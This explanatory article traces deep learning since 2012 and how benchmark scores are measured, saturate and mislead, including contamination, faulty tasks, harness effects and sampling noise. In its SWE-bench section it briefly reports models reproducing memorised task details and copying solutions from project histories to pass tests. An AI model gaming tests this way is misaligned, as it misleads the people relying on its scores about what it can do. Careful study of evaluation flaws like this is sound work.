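# Measuring AI progress since 2012: benchmarks, compute trends and the criticisms of deep learning

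## Deep learning since 2012 and the dispute over its progress

Deep learning is a technique for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most well-known AI systems of the past decade use it, from photo search to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its rise is usually dated to 2012, when a University of Toronto team used a neural network to win an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Scores on AI tests and the computing power used in training have both risen since then. Researchers still disagree about what the scores show and how long the rise can last, partly because they are answering different questions.

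### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … the unit's output is then

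y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many layers. In a network that classifies images, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer gives one score per category. According to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the technique's pioneers, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The network learns these stages during training, without engineers designing them.

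Training means adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors on data. The program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error E. For each weight it then works out how fast E would change if that weight went up slightly (the gradient), and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single weight of 0.5 and no ReLU. Given an input of 2 it outputs 1, and suppose the right answer is 3. If E is half the squared difference, E is 2 and the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With η at 0.1 the weight rises to 0.9, the output to 1.8, and the error drops to 0.72. Real networks have millions of weights or more, and a procedure known as backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to get all their gradients in one backward pass from the output layer. The program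 repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling.

Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. A unit with 1,000 inputs uses roughly 2,000 FLOP every time it runs. Training repeats this across all the units, examples and passes, which is why hardware matters so much.

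A network with enough weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore report results on a test set, a separate collection of examples not used in training. But the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, and real-world data often differs from both, a problem called distribution shift. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) call it unrealistic to assume that real-world data matches the training data, and observe that the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

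### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers released the test images but withheld the labels. Teams sent their predictions to a server and learned the results only when the competition closed. The contest was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Its best-known score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. Programs got five guesses because a photograph may show several objects while its label names only one.

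According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and only one was entered in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built that system, which later became known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error is usually given as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but the results that Russakovsky and colleagues list show that the 15.3% entry had trained on extra images from a larger ImageNet release. With only the contest's own data, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, still about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The runner-up did about as well as the best entry from the year before (25.8%). Progress seems to have been slowing for the older methods, in which engineers designed by hand the features that a program looked for.

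AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, and took six days to train on two graphics processing units (GPUs), according to *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022). GPUs are chips designed for drawing images, but they are also very good at doing many multiplications at once. LeCun and colleagues attributed AlexNet's success to efficient use of GPUs, ReLUs, dropout (switching off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them) and extra training examples made by distorting existing ones.

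AlexNet used an old design, the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can recognise in one corner a pattern it learned in another. By the late 1990s, a system built around such a network was already reading over a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Bengio and colleagues concede that, apart from a few novelties, AlexNet was basically the kind of network LeCun's group had been developing for years. LeCun has an obvious interest in that view, but it fits the facts, since most of what had changed by 2012 was the amount of labelled data and the computing power to use it.

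By the late 1990s, most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks. They commonly thought that training would get stuck in poor solutions, where no small change to the weights helps. AlexNet's result changed the field because it contradicted this view publicly, on a test that AlexNet's developers had not written and whose answers they could not see. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and many start-ups soon had their own projects. The winning error rate kept falling and reached 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

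AlexNet's priority is disputed. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, Schmidhuber (2013) points out that convolutional networks on GPUs were winning contests before AlexNet, including a 2011 traffic-sign competition in which the winning network did twice as well as humans. Deep networks had also set records in speech recognition from 2009. Schmidhuber is defending his own team's claim, but the examples are valid, and they suggest that 2012 was the year the wider research community changed its mind about a technique that had begun to work a little earlier.

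### From image classifiers to agents

AlexNet could only classify images, and it needed a hand-made label for every training image. Labels are expensive and carry little information. Bengio and colleagues note that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories. The 1.2 million labels in the contest's training data therefore hold at most about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Text is far more plentiful than labelled images, and a model trained to predict the text itself needs no labels.

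Researchers first did this with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and kept a running summary of what had come before. These were hard to train because the gradients tended to explode or shrink to nothing over long stretches of text. LeCun and colleagues expected recurrent networks to improve greatly once they learned to attend selectively to parts of a sentence. They were right about the value of attention, but the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, used it without recurrence and so did not read word by word.

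In rough outline, a network that uses attention represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and derives three more vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. In the sentence "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the network compares the query for "it" with the key for every word and scales the match scores so that they add up to 1. If "cup" gets 0.8 and "table" 0.1, the new vector for "it" is 0.8 times the value of "cup", plus 0.1 times the value of "table", plus small amounts of the other words' values. A transformer stacks many layers of this operation and makes good use of GPUs because it processes all the words of a training text at once.

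Developers first train a transformer on huge quantities of text to predict missing or upcoming words. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a language model. They then adapt the model to a purpose, such as answering questions, by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers had usually built a separate network for each task, but a single pretrained model could translate, summarise and write code.

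A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. A reward provides even less information than a label, so the method needs many attempts. It is most practical on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success automatically, such as sums with known answers or code that can be run against tests. Training of this kind produced the reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Three years earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described deep learning for tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps as still in its infancy.

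An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, which covers a model launched in September 2026, describes a company demonstration in which the system ordered food while it programmed a game. Agents are harder to measure because they need a harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Engadget reports a warning that developers do not all set up their models the same way for one prominent test, and that a feature such as persistent memory can change the result. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, whereas AlexNet's 16.4% result reflected only a network.

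Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and a model rarely remains one for long. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship model between 9 and 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Three questions about progress

Arguments about whether AI is really progressing tend to mix three separate questions: whether test scores have risen, whether the scores mean what people claim, and whether the inputs behind them, chiefly computing power, better algorithms and data, can keep growing.

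Scores on ImageNet rose after 2012, and from 2015 the winning programs had lower error rates than the roughly 5% that a trained person achieves, so they were described as "super-human". But the test involved naming 1,000 fixed categories in photographs that the organisers had collected from Flickr and search engines. A program can beat a person at that and still be worse at making sense of a street scene, so it is consistent to accept the score and reject the description.

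Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model reached the top of an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 59 points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon overtook it with 65. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best result on the same firm's test of factual recall and made-up answers, but that was only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. These results do not show that the index is wrong, but they suggest that ranking as the "most intelligent" model does not establish that a model is reliable.

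Whether the inputs to AI can keep growing is also a separate question. Someone could believe that today's models have real and general abilities and still expect progress to slow soon because chips, electricity, money or text will run short. It is also possible that companies will find the resources for another decade of growth and spend them on systems that are good mainly at tests. *Ten Years after ImageNet* claimed in 2022 that, in effect, only big corporations had the expertise, computation and data to scale AI properly. That claim leaves open whether the results are worth the money.

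Critics of deep learning generally accept that scores have risen, but they argue that a network mostly captures patterns in its training data, so it does well on similar test questions but worse when conditions change. It also needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new, which suggests that it is missing something about how people learn. If so, more data and larger networks will confine the failures to rarer situations but not eliminate them, and each further improvement will take more resources. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out ten such concerns in 2018. Bengio and colleagues, who received computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, also list the need for so many examples and the weakness under changed conditions as problems to fix. Unlike the harsher critics, they expect the solutions to come from within deep learning.

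In 2015 LeCun and colleagues predicted that deep learning would have many more successes in the near future, because it needs very little engineering by hand and can easily take advantage of more computation and data. Their prediction has largely held across images, speech, text and code, and several tasks that once looked out of reach became possible with a larger model or a new stage of training. Given this record, optimists consider present weaknesses poor evidence of a permanent limit. They also argue that a system can be useful without learning the way a child does, and that better algorithms may make up some of the difference if computation and data grow more slowly. But this case relies on extrapolating from past progress. A method that has overcome many obstacles may still meet one that it cannot, and high scores on familiar kinds of problem are limited evidence about unfamiliar ones.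 Critics and optimists most need a test they would both accept for those unfamiliar problems.

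## How benchmark scores rose and then ran out of room

Since ImageNet, AI researchers have mostly responded to a test becoming too easy by writing a harder one. The table covers seven of these benchmarks up to November 2026. The first score for each is the best one published around its launch. The last column gives the number of months from launch to saturation, when a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. Nobody records saturation dates consistently, so the column also names the event used as a sign of saturation.

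| Benchmark | Launch | First score | Latest score | Human reference | Months to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (top-5 accuracy) | 2010 | 71.8% | 97.75% (2017) | about 95% | about 84 (final contest) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | about 91 | 87.1 | 14 (best system passed the human score) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | about 91 | 89.8 | 20 (best system passed the human score) |
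| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | about 92% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | 39 (best model passed the estimate) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | 95.45% | 81.3% (experts) | at most 34 (a testing firm retired it) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 9% | 74.2%, with tools | none for the whole test | not yet clearly saturated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% (original problems) | 97.6% (corrected problems) | none | 14 (its publisher declared it saturated) |

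GLUE and SuperGLUE average a system's results over several English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Crowd workers with brief training set the human scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE, while MMLU's human score of 89.8% is its developers' estimate of what experts in each subject would get. Google's Gemini Ultra passed that estimate in December 2023, but only when Google sampled 32 answers to each question.

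GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On the larger GPQA collection, experts in the relevant field scored 65% and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, according to the benchmark catalogue labindex.pages.dev. Experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset, but this somewhat overstates their ability because GPQA's developers chose questions that experts had tended to get right.

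Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Humanity's Last Exam as a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions intended to be the last academic test of its kind. Its developers tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those the models failed, which partly explains the low first score.

These seven benchmarks did not become steadily shorter-lived, although people often claim that benchmarks do. GLUE lasted 14 months, and the later MMLU lasted more than three years. A test's lifespan depends heavily on how hard it was at the start. The size of the score gains has changed more than the lifespans. GLUE scores rose by about 17 points in 14 months, while Tier 4 scores rose by more than 90 points in the same length of time.

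The models released in October and November 2026 add little to this record, mainly because testers have switched to other tests. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, updated in September, says the firm no longer runs the test on new models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February, still has the top score there. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations, and the firm now uses HLE-Diamond. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

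Anthropic itself reported Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% on the full exam, according to TecAdmin. Part of the rise may come from tools, which Fable 5.2 had and the first models did not. OpenAI seems to have stopped advertising these tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from the company's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, and none of them is among the seven in the table.

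### FrontierMath before and after the correction

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI announced the first problems in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and added the hardest part, Tier 4, in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* discloses that OpenAI supports the project. This matters because an OpenAI model holds the record on Tier 4.

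In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June fixed or removed 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

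FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable, because the problems and some of the procedures for checking answers differ. A faulty reference answer can also cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement.

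In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction can explain only a small part of the rise from about 5%, which was two or three of the original 50 problems. Even if the best model of July 2025 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 43, or 35%.

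### What a percentage hides

Equal gains in percentage points can remove very different shares of a model's errors. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 to 55 correct answers removes five of 50 errors, or a tenth. Going from 90 to 95 removes five of ten, or half. Both gains look the same on a chart, but only the second halves the number of mistakes that someone checking the model's work will find.

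When accuracy is close to 100%, large improvements can look like a plateau. The best ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.6% in 2012 to 97.75% in 2017, an increase of about a sixth, but the 2017 winner made about one-seventh as many mistakes as AlexNet, the 2012 winner.

Counting a model's errors is useful only while those errors come from the model rather than from faulty questions. According to labindex.pages.dev, Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 94%. The best published score is 95.45%, so the top model may have no real mistakes left to fix. The first and third models on Vals AI's list are 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half questions.

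### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and scores may diverge again with a new kind of model. The definition doesn't include human performance because models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another. By this definition, the table's dates for GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU are only approximate.

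To turn the idea into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark with n questions. With s₁ as the best score and s₅ as the fifth, they first estimate how large a gap chance alone might produce:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

They then divide the actual gap by this estimate and convert the result into an index S between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

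When the gap is small compared with the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. The five best GPQA Diamond scores on Vals AI's page range from 93.94% to 95.45%, a gap of 1.5 points. With 198 questions, SE is 8.4 points, so R is 0.18 and S is 0.97.

The usual formula for SE divides by n, but this one divides by √n. Akhtar and colleagues made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate. With n in place of √n, the GPQA Diamond index falls to 0.64, which counts as only moderate saturation.

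The study applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from the reports that large developers publish with their models. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice tests held up no worse than tests with open answers, and tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but the study could hardly have detected one with only four private benchmarks.

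The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n in the formula, the order barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. They also found that larger tests saturate less, but this is partly because of the formula. A larger n shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap.

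The index also uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so it measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. Five models that scored between 10% and 12% on a 100-question test would get an index of 0.98, despite getting about 90% of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and does not mean that models have mastered the task.

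### Getting more out of a saturated test

Harder tests take time and money to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, proposes using old tests for longer by examining how models reach their answers. For example, two models may get the same score on a problem that one solves directly and the other solves after several false starts. The difference is visible in their transcripts, the full records of their attempts.

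The researchers tested this by recreating saturation with past models. For each half-year, they selected the questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and used these easy questions to stand in for a saturated benchmark. A language model judge then compared pairs of correct solutions to these questions. The researchers used its comparisons between newer models and older models of known ability to predict how the newer models would do on the harder questions.

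Across 16 models, this method's squared prediction error was 5.3 times lower than a baseline's. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which assumes no progress. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning, so outside testers may not be able to use the method where they most need it.

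It also failed to beat the baseline in mathematics and science in four of the ten periods tested. It underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 because the judge had only older kinds of model to compare them with. This is a serious weakness, since testers would want to detect a sudden jump in ability.

### Fast progress or narrow tests

Quick saturation may mean that models are improving fast, or that the tests cover a narrow range of skills and developers have learned to train for them, or both. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have repeatedly optimised models against a fixed target, but they concede that they cannot establish the cause from their data.

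*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scores 12%. Designers want tests that current models fail, so a low first score mostly reflects how they chose the tasks and doesn't prove that earlier gains were hollow. For the same reason, a steep rise from a very low start is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks.

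Fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after a model's training, would be more informative than the old ones. The model's score should hold up if it had gained the ability and fall if it had mainly adapted to the old test. If models are really improving, their scores should also rise on tests of the same ability that developers do not train for or advertise.

Unsolved mathematics problems are an even stricter check, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They gave five models a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI recorded in late October that mathematicians and AI systems had since solved 17 of the 68 between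 them.

The two solved conjectures are hard to explain as practice on a familiar test, so at least part of the rise in mathematics scores reflects real ability. Tier 4 was still a poor guide to how far that ability extends, because its problems had known answers and a model that scored 97.6% on them failed on 66 of the 68 open problems. For the science and general-knowledge tests in the table, the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from preparation for the test.

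## Why a higher score may not mean a better model

To produce a benchmark score, someone decides which ability to measure, collects questions, runs a model on them with particular software, marks the answers and picks a result to publish. A mistake at any of these stages can change the score even if the model stays the same. Some mistakes shift every model's score by a similar amount. These distort claims about how good models are but leave the rate of improvement roughly right. Other mistakes have a larger effect on scores over time, which can look like progress.

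### What the test is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning in a language model cannot be observed directly either. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, measures it by checking whether a model's final number matches the right answer. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence about its reasoning in general, since the model might still do badly on an argument with no numbers in it.

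In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark developers deal with this problem. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, then a language model to narrow those to 522. Twenty-nine experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and they answered a standard set of questions about each one.

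Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get, which can bias a test in ways its developers don't notice. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so it is a poor test of how a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

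The review ends with eight recommendations. Bean and colleagues want developers to define the ability they are testing, measure it separately from other skills, choose representative questions and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also want checks for contamination, statistical comparisons between models, an analysis of models' errors, and an argument that the test is valid. They applied the list to GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, although they thought contamination had probably raised scores over time.

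The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely quoted.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not otherwise solve.

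Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They then compared each model's scores on GSM8K and the new set, called GSM1k.

This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked people to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, and people were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other participants solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

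The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But even the contaminated models could solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k and still solved over half of its problems.

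The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. This is reassuring about school mathematics in 2024, but less so about harder tests, where remembering an answer helps a model more.

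### A test set used for years

Researchers can fit models to a test without training on it. If they try many designs, keep the ones that score best and repeat this for years, they may end up with designs that suit that test's particular questions. By 2019 researchers had been doing this with ImageNet for almost a decade.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on 10,000 new images, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. The photographs had been uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and the workers who checked the labels received the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test images. Counting only a model's first guess, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

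The researchers split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point. If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should have lost more than older ones, because their designers had had more years to adjust to the old images. They actually lost slightly less. Across all the models, the results fitted a straight line:

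new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For each point models gained on the old images, they gained 1.11 points on the new ones, and their ranking hardly changed. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets by how often workers agreed that an image fitted its label. These agreement rates were noisy, so some poorly fitting images got into the new set by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

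The progress on ImageNet was therefore real, but the exact scores depended on small details of how people had chosen the images. This weakens the claim that the models were "super-human". The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones, and the human figure of about 95% came from the old images.

### Faulty questions and the history of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. The model passes if tests it has not seen show that the patch fixes the problem and doesn't break anything else the tests cover.

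Some of these tests rejected correct patches, and some task descriptions were too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it in most announcements of new models. Epoch AI estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the tasks still had errors.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. That rate applies only to the hard tasks in the audit, but the 82 faulty tasks still make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those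 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to it.

The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three problems.

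The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, apparently from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. The audit doesn't establish how many points contamination added, but contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers a name missing from the description can pass a test that a model solving the problem independently would fail.

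OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit that estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. That estimate is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

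A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were outside the group of 200, so at least 56 of the passes came from tasks that OpenAI considered broken. By the same count, tests that checked too little were the main fault in about 30 tasks. In the other cases, the model either coped with the fault or supplied a requirement missing from the description, which it may have guessed, remembered or copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

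Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing good software. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by AI models and would have rejected many that passed the tests. This is a failure of construct validity if people take the score as a measure of useful programming, and removing the faulty tasks would not fix it.

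Faulty tasks don't necessarily change the ranking of models much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.958). The corrections to FrontierMath had a similar effect.

### Harness and computing budget

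A different harness can change a score as much as a new version of the model might. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Even with the same harness, a model's score can depend on the computer running the test. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times, changing only the limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

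The experiment also suggests that scores change with the limits because different limits reward different ways of working. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, and its score rose by almost 4 points. In one task, some models begin by installing large software packages. This works with plenty of memory, but with tight limits the program crashes before the model has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed either way.

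On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points on coding tests like this one unless the testers have documented and matched the conditions.

### How much of a score is chance

A test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would give a different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error, or typical size of this random variation, is

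SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.6 points on a test of 43 questions, the number in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, and 2.2 points on a test of 500. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true ability of about 35% to 65% on the smaller test and about 46% to 54% on the larger one.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores. If there are n questions and only one of the models gets d of them right, the standard error of the gap is roughly (√d)/n. For example, if model A alone solves 30 of 500 questions and model B alone solves 20, A leads by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4, so the lead could easily be luck. Readers can't do this calculation if a developer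 publishes only the total scores.

An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't make up for having too few questions.

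### Publishing only the best result

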